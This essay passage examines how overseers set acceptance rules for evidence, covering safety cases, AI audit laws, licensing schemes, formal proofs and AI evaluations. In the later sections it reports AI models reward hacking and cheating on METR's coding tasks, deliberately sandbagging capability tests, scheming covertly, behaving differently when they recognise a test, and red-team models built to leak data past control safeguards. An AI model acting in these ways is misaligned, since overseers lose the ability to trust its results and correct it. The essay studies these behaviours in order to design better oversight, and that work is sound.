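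If its model succeeds at the tasks, a developer cannot use this argument and has to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), also partly from the institute, considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak secret data. A red team (testers who play the attacker) builds models that deliberately try to get data past the safeguards. The case depends on three claims: that the red team got its models to perform as well as they can, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer was cautious when it used the results to estimate the chance of a leak.

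Even a perfect test result may not show that the risk is acceptably low. If all 300 test attempts fail, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 attempt in 100 would succeed. An agent that could make 100 attempts before anyone noticed might then have up to a 63 per cent chance of leaking something. The reviewer therefore needs a limit on the overall risk as well as a passing score for the test.

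### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases come from industries where an accident can kill many people and the operator knows its equipment better than any inspector. In Britain they developed in the nuclear industry after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Offshore oil companies had to write them from 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. Railway companies had to write them from 1994, when the government privatised the network.

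The best-known failure of a safety case is from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified this danger.

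Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left over 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence's project team rated the risk of a fire from the hot pipe as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

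A rule fixed in advance might have stopped part of this. If the ministry had announced that it would refuse any case with a potentially fatal hazard still open, the project team would have had to break a written rule to accept this one. But the same rule would have given the team another reason to call the hazard tolerable and so close it on paper. Only someone who examined the pipe, or at least read the reports, could have caught that error. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that people could understand, and a new name, "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong.

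AI developers could easily repeat the mistake, since they often have a release date before they finish the safety work. An overseer might look for signs that a safety case can still change the decision, such as past refusals or hazards the developer found while writing it.

### What an overseer could announce in advance

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They define "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An acceptance rule would need to state that limit and how confident the developer must be that the system stays within it.

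The rule should also name the tests that the developer must run and treat an unreported result as evidence of danger. Otherwise a developer could run many tests and report only the reassuring results, as a researcher could without a plan fixed in advance.

Reviewers also need enough access to test the claims themselves. Like the judge with two witnesses, they should choose which claim to examine only after the developer has submitted its whole case. They could repeat the final tests with access to the model alone, but they would also need the testers' records to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

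The published proposals differ in when the developer must make its case. The template from Goemans and colleagues relies on tests of a finished model. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, covers training runs that are still under way. The developer cannot yet test the finished model, so it must argue from its safeguards and from smaller or partly trained models. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it held off on its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. An early case provides weaker evidence about the final model, but a case made after training cannot prevent harm during training.

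### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act puts much of the burden on developers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission will reject the argument unless the developer supports it well.

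The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code drafted under the Act, sets out one way to meet these duties. A developer that signs it must define how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally using measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin, and it may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also give the Commission its reasons and describe the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The result is close to a safety case, although the developer sets its own acceptance criteria.

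Under the Act, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, but by the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence. Unlike the code, the standard will create a presumption that a developer that complies with it has met the duties it covers. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta took on that task when it declined to sign the code in 2025.

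A developer cannot gain much by saying nothing, because the Commission can request documents and fine one that withholds them. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the EU rules and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework's process applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that they get around oversight. OpenAI's own policies therefore still govern much of what happens before release.

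### Three American state laws

California's SB 813 originally would have given developers a reason to seek certification. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version in which a legal presumption might have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits. A later draft would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and "advanced safety" standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

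The act that the governor signed on September 9, 2026, creates neither a presumption nor a defence. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by 2028 how to recognise "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers are not required to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, promoted it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

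The lost presumption may have mattered less than it seems. Someone who sues a developer for carelessness normally has to prove it already, so a presumption that certified developers had been careful would change the outcome mainly if it took unusually strong evidence to overturn, or if it stopped a court from inferring carelessness from the accident. The presumption could also have done harm, because developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier.

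A companion act regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI developers' compliance with state law must register first. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules.

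Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law follows California's and New York's in many respects, but that only Illinois requires annual independent audits. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

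The audit covers compliance, not safety. Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer describes how it defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the state can penalise it for not following its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which was the main thing missing from developers' policies. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that pledges to finish its tests every three months can break the law by being late, while one that pledges to test "as appropriate" probably cannot.

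The law treats a missing audit as a violation in itself. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. For any company required to have an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer that expected a bad report to cost it $5 million in sales would lose less by skipping the audit and paying the penalty, unless customers assumed that the audit would have gone badly. They would have good reason to assume this, since everyone would know that the developer could have had an audit.

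| Law | Who has to show what | Standard | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must show that it complies, through the code or another adequate route | Acceptable risk, by criteria that a developer following the code sets itself | Fines for withholding information that the Commission requests |
| California SB 813 | Someone suing over harm still has to prove her case | The usual civil standard, with an audit as relevant evidence | No penalty, because audits are voluntary |
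| California AB 1405 | The auditor must register and stay independent | Rules for auditors, with none for the safety of AI systems | An auditor who doesn't register cannot sell audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer must obtain an audit, and the attorney general must prove any violation | Substantial compliance with the act | A fine for having no audit |

### Licenses that only good models can profit from

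An AI regulator could also offer a menu like the one for drug companies, from which nobody with a failing product can profit. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible if the regulator sees only test results. A developer pays an entry fee *C* and chooses a license, which sets how much it can earn for each possible test result, up to a limit *R*. The regulator wants a menu that meets two conditions:

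- A developer whose model breaks the requirements does not expect to recover its fee under any license.
- A developer whose model meets them expects a profit from at least one license.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists exactly when the probability distributions of the failing models' test results form a *credal set*, which is a closed and convex set of distributions. Convex means that a random mixture of two failing models also fails. Closed means, roughly, that a model exactly on the borderline fails.

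This is because a license pays a mixture of two models the average of what it pays each of them, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. If two models fail the requirements but their mixture meets them, the regulator must therefore either keep out a developer who complies or let in one who doesn't. This conflict never arises when the set of failing models is closed and convex, because for any model outside the set, some license pays it more than the fee on average while paying every failing model no more than the fee.

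Many sensible requirements are not convex. Suppose a medical model must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for both men and women. Model A is right 95 per cent of the time for men and 65 per cent for women, and model B is the reverse. Both models fail, but a developer who chooses between them at random for each patient is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups, and so passes. Singh and colleagues regard this as a way around the rules, because neither model has improved. Patients might disagree, since each group now gets the required accuracy on average.

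The regulator could instead require a high average across the two groups. The average would have to be above 87.5 per cent to exclude every model that fails for either group, including one that is right 75 per cent of the time for men and always right for women. That threshold would also exclude a model that is right 85 per cent of the time for both groups. Requiring an average above 80 per cent would admit that model, but also one that is always right for men and right only 65 per cent of the time for women.

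The problem is less serious with a long test than in the theorem, where a license depends on a single draw of evidence. A long test wrongly deters only developers who barely comply. Suppose the fee is 15, the limit is 250, and a developer earns the full 250 if its model gets at least 78 per cent of 1,000 questions right for each group. The random mixture of A and B passes about 90 per cent of the time. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time for one group and always right for the other passes less than 2 per cent of the time, so its developer expects to earn about 4, less than the fee, and stays out.

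By the same condition as for drug trials, a license that costs 15 and pays 250 for passing a test deters bad models if they pass at most 6 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues also construct licenses from a method called *testing by betting*. The developer starts with an amount equal to its fee, bets on each test question, and ends with a license worth

*C* × (1 + λ₁(*h*₁ − τ)) × (1 + λ₂(*h*₂ − τ)) × …, up to the limit *R*.

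Here *h* is the score on a question, τ is the average score the model must exceed, and λ is the size of the bet, which the developer chooses. Suppose the model must be right more than 80 per cent of the time and the developer sets λ at 0.625. Each right answer multiplies the developer's amount by 1.125, and each wrong one halves it. For a model that is right exactly 80 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so its developer cannot expect to end with more than the fee. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will typically grow the amount from 15 to 250 in about 80 questions.

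In one of their experiments, models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. In the training data, 95 per cent of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background. With a fee of 15 and a limit of 250, the developer of a model trained to avoid this shortcut reached the limit, while the developer of an ordinary model could not recover the fee. The difference came from the hard pictures, such as water birds on land.

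Another experiment used a fairness requirement that a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups differ by less than 60 percentage points. The betting score overstated this difference, which deterred some developers whose models only just complied. For example, a model with rates of 10 and 65 per cent meets the requirement, but its developer would lose money on average.

The developers in these experiments were simulated. The analysis assumes that real developers know how good their models are and care about average profit, and that their models behave the same way in use as in the test. A developer who is wrongly confident will pay the fee and enter. The scheme also works through sales, so it doesn't constrain a company that wants a powerful model for its own research, and a limit on earnings would do little to repair the harm from a catastrophe.

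### Standards, auditors and small companies

Critics of mandatory audits often object that nobody has agreed what counts as good evidence. Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". A supporter replied that business depends on audited accounts, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. But accountants have detailed rules for what a company's figures should contain, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. California's timetable leaves time for some of the missing work, since the agency must publish its criteria for expert auditors by 2028, a year before registration becomes compulsory. Illinois's first audits are also due from 2028, so some auditors may have to start with little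 official guidance.

Auditors also get their fees from the companies they audit. SB 813 and the Illinois General Assembly's final text both forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. They assigned pollution auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. None of the three state laws assigns auditors this way. The Indian auditors also measured smoke against a fixed legal limit, whereas an AI auditor in Illinois must judge whether a company has substantially followed its own policy.

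Small companies are mostly exempt from these costs, since SB 813 is voluntary and the Illinois audit applies only above $500 million in revenue. However, revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a model as powerful as any on the market and owe no audit. Lawmakers could close this gap by basing the audit requirement on training computation alone, since few small companies can afford 10²⁶ calculations.

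## AI systems that submit their own work for acceptance

An AI system can submit more work in a day than its users could read in a month. Much of that work goes first to an automatic overseer, such as a test suite that runs the system's code, a grader (often another AI model) that scores its answers, or a proof checker that checks its mathematics. Someone has to write the acceptance rule before the work arrives. During training, the rule also shapes the system's behavior, because whatever earns acceptance becomes more common. An AI system can therefore act like a sender who wants acceptance, even if it has no wants in the ordinary sense.

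### Accepting only machine-checked proofs

The strictest such rule accepts a mathematical result only if it comes with a proof in a formal language such as Lean. The sender writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Unless the kernel has a bug, no sender can get a proof accepted for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, so a Lean proof is close to pure hard evidence. Such bugs are rare, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions one.

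On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some only to clarify assumptions or update a citation.

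The number of withdrawals was still three in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

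The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. A researcher who tests 20 outcomes and reports only the one success has weak evidence, but the failures don't weaken the Lean proofs, because a valid proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. The failures do matter for informal proofs, because human reviewers can miss flaws. Suppose 300 of the attempts produced sound proofs and 3,700 produced flawed ones, and reviewers missed the flaw 2 per cent of the time. They would accept 74 flawed proofs along with the 300 sound ones, so about one accepted proof in five would be wrong.

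Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). That rule would have held back the three withdrawn papers, but also more than half of the other results. If one in ten of the results without Lean proofs is seriously wrong, the rule delays nine good results for each bad one it stops. The delay may be temporary, since OpenAI can add formal proofs later. Mathematicians also have good reason to wait, because they build on each other's work and an error in one paper can spread to others.

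### Proving the wrong theorem

A formal proof establishes only the formal statement. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement should be that for every number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. If the writer puts "or" instead of "and", the statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes, and the kernel will correctly accept a short proof of it.

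Even careful people make mistakes when they state theorems formally. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that mathematicians translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Seven other translations matched the original paper, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections, according to the same dataset paper.

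The 50 translations fully qualify as an acceptance rule because people fixed and checked the statements before any system submitted a proof. By October 2, the best system had proved 40 of them. In OpenAI's release, by contrast, the sender supplied both the statement and the proof. On October 10, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had done the necessary checks systematically.

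Those checks are harder for some theorems than for others. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging it.

OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory was much harder to check. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and part of a million-dollar prize problem is to prove that it exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI announced an existence proof on October 26 and gave it to a committee of five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof has about a million lines of Lean code and a 1,147-page written version, which the committee did not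 claim to fully understand. The committee accepted the result on November 10, after checking that the code matched the problem.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in a later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang-Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

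*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post from the day after the committee released the code, argues that this is not enough because OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless the solver also establishes other properties. The prize's terms were set long before the proof, so critics and supporters can at least argue about a fixed text. If OpenAI's own formal theorem had been the only standard, the submission would have met it automatically.

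The written paper can also differ from the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The false proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The chatbot's Lean proof used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the kernel accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

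They found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one step in the paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and uses a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Readers can therefore rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to check any step from the paper separately before reusing it.

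### Passing the test without doing the task

Few tasks have anything as reliable as a proof checker. For most work the overseer relies on a substitute, such as a set of tests for a computer program, and a sender may be able to meet the fixed rule without doing the task. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, if a program is supposed to sort any list of numbers but the grader tries it on only five lists, a program that just stores the sorted versions of those five will pass.

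A system can reward hack without intending to deceive. Suppose 1 in 100 of its attempts at a hard task is right, and the tests accept every right attempt and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until an attempt passes, that attempt will be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The cost of a trial can deter a company with a useless drug, but an AI system's attempts cost very little. If training rewards every pass, the wrong answers that pass will also become more common.

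How an evaluator treats such answers can decide the result of an evaluation. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. With METR's usual set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested.

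| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given, because the estimate is far outside the reliable range |

For example, suppose a model solves two of ten long tasks properly, fails two and cheats on six. Its estimated success rate is 20 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 80 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as success. None of these figures measures how many of the six tasks it cheated on the model could have solved properly.

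The best rule depends on the decision. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Doing the same could mislead a reviewer worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. METR had fixed a rule in advance but used its discretion when it saw how much the result depended on that rule.

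METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A rule that punishes cheating only when an overseer detects it favors cheating that goes unnoticed.

### Tests that reject correct work

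Fixed tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. It accepts a model's solution if the repaired program passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

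A test can fail a correct solution by requiring something that the task description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name. A skilled programmer would have to guess the name, but a model that had seen the original solution in training could remember it and pass. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. Training on such a test would reward remembering the answer rather than solving the problem.

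The audited problems were not a random sample, so the share of flawed tests in the rest of the benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 problems with flawed tests alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so differences of a few points between the best models could reflect which of them met the unstated requirements through guesswork or memorisation.

### Training a model to produce checkable work

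An overseer can train the sender to produce work that is easier to check, rather than improve the tests. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together. The prover always argued for acceptance, and the training rewarded the verifier for judging correctly. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a plus sign, and the prover could direct it to a small part of the picture. The prover learned to point to the plus sign when there was one, but when there wasn't, nothing it could point to would help its case.

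The verifier in these games benefits from committing to its acceptance rule before the prover moves, because the prover then has to find evidence that meets the rule. If the prover moves first, it may do better by sending messages that reveal nothing, since informative messages would expose the cases the verifier should reject.

Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the method to language models that solved school mathematics problems. They repeated these steps:

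1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They rewarded a larger "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They rewarded a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
4. They retrained the verifier on solutions from both.

The verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as before the training. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method helps only if the overseer can be sure which kind of prover it has trained.

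Later work has applied related training to full mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs that an AI verifier would accept, and added a check on whether the faults the verifier reported were real. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it was rewarded more for admitting a fault than for falsely claiming that a proof was complete. This resembles truth-leaning, except that the training creates the preference for honesty instead of assuming it. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students.

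A weaker model can sometimes catch errors that stronger ones miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof of a number theory conjecture that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI systems, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, found no error. OSVerify, a checking tool running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. It also found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although their main conclusions survived revision. These results don't show how often OSVerify objects to a sound proof, which an overseer would also need to know before using it to decide which proofs to accept.

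### Senders that may want a low score

In all these examples, the sender does better by appearing more capable. A test for dangerous abilities can reverse this, because a high score may lead the developer to restrict or retrain the model. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that high scores would cause the developer to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent when the documents gave it a reason to do well.

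The theorem about the dean assumes that every type wants a higher reward. If the reward is the overseer's estimate of the model's ability, this assumption fails for a model that would rather look weak. Even if every model wanted a low estimate, the overseer couldn't reverse the unravelling argument by suspecting any model that didn't prove its weakness. Like the good pianist who bangs on the keys, a model can fail any test that it could pass, so a harmless model has no proof of its weakness that a dangerous one couldn't imitate.

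Suppose 30 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. If all 100 try their best, the test identifies the 30. If those 30 fail on purpose, they all get the same score, and the overseer has to release all 100 or none. It should release none if releasing a dangerous model is more than 7/3 times as harmful as withholding a safe one. Announcing a different passing score in advance doesn't help.

The overseer can instead try to change the evidence by training the model further. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team train some models to underperform and another try to identify them, which the second team could not do reliably. Further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An overseer can therefore use such training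 to estimate what a model can do, but an improvement doesn't prove that the model was holding back.

An overseer could also reduce the advantage of a low score, for example by promising to release a capable model with safeguards instead of refusing it. As with the professors who preferred a salary near 50, the promise could lead the sender to reveal evidence only if the sender expected the overseer to keep it. No one knows whether current AI models have preferences stable enough for such a promise to work.

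Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. A year later, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment.

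A model's ability to recognise a test matters most in tests of conduct. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly took forbidden actions from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. But models took fewer such actions when they were more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

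### Public, hidden and random tests

An overseer who cannot rely on a proof checker has to decide how much of the test to reveal. Publishing every question tells honest senders what to do, but it also lets others prepare only for those questions. Hiding the answers makes memorization harder. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran the First Proof challenge, which used ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten in the organizers' own trials, but only two of the proofs were correct.

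OpenAI entered the First Proof challenge with an unreleased model and at first thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. Models have improved greatly since then, but secrecy still protects only against memorization. As OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

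Hidden tests can also hide the overseer's mistakes, because outsiders cannot object to an unfair question they haven't seen. The requirements should therefore be public even when the questions are secret. The sender who could show only two facts out of five needed to know which pairs the overseer would accept, and a programmer likewise needs to know whether a function must have a particular name.

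Random tests keep some advantages of both published and secret tests. The overseer publishes the requirements and a large pool of possible questions, then draws a few after the sender has submitted its work, so the sender cannot tell which parts of the work it could safely neglect.

| Rule | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | Hidden requirements, since anyone can inspect the test | A sender can prepare for those questions alone |
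| Hidden questions | Memorization, as long as they stay secret | Outsiders cannot find flawed questions, and repeated use reveals information |
| Random questions from a public pool | Work that meets only a few known tests | The pool must be too large to memorize |

A program that gives the right result for only 80 per cent of possible inputs can still pass a test of 20 inputs if the overseer publishes them in advance, because the sender can make sure that the program handles all of them. If the overseer instead draws the 20 inputs at random, the program passes only about 1.2 per cent of the time. But a sender who can submit 60 such programs, each tested on a new draw, has about an even chance that at least one will pass. The overseer therefore also has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as the number increases.

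Choosing questions at random doesn't prevent a model from deliberately scoring low, because it can fail any question the overseer draws. Random selection may make tests harder for the model to recognize if the overseer draws cases from its ordinary work, where nothing marks the ones that will be examined. But ordinary work has no answer key, so someone has to judge each case.
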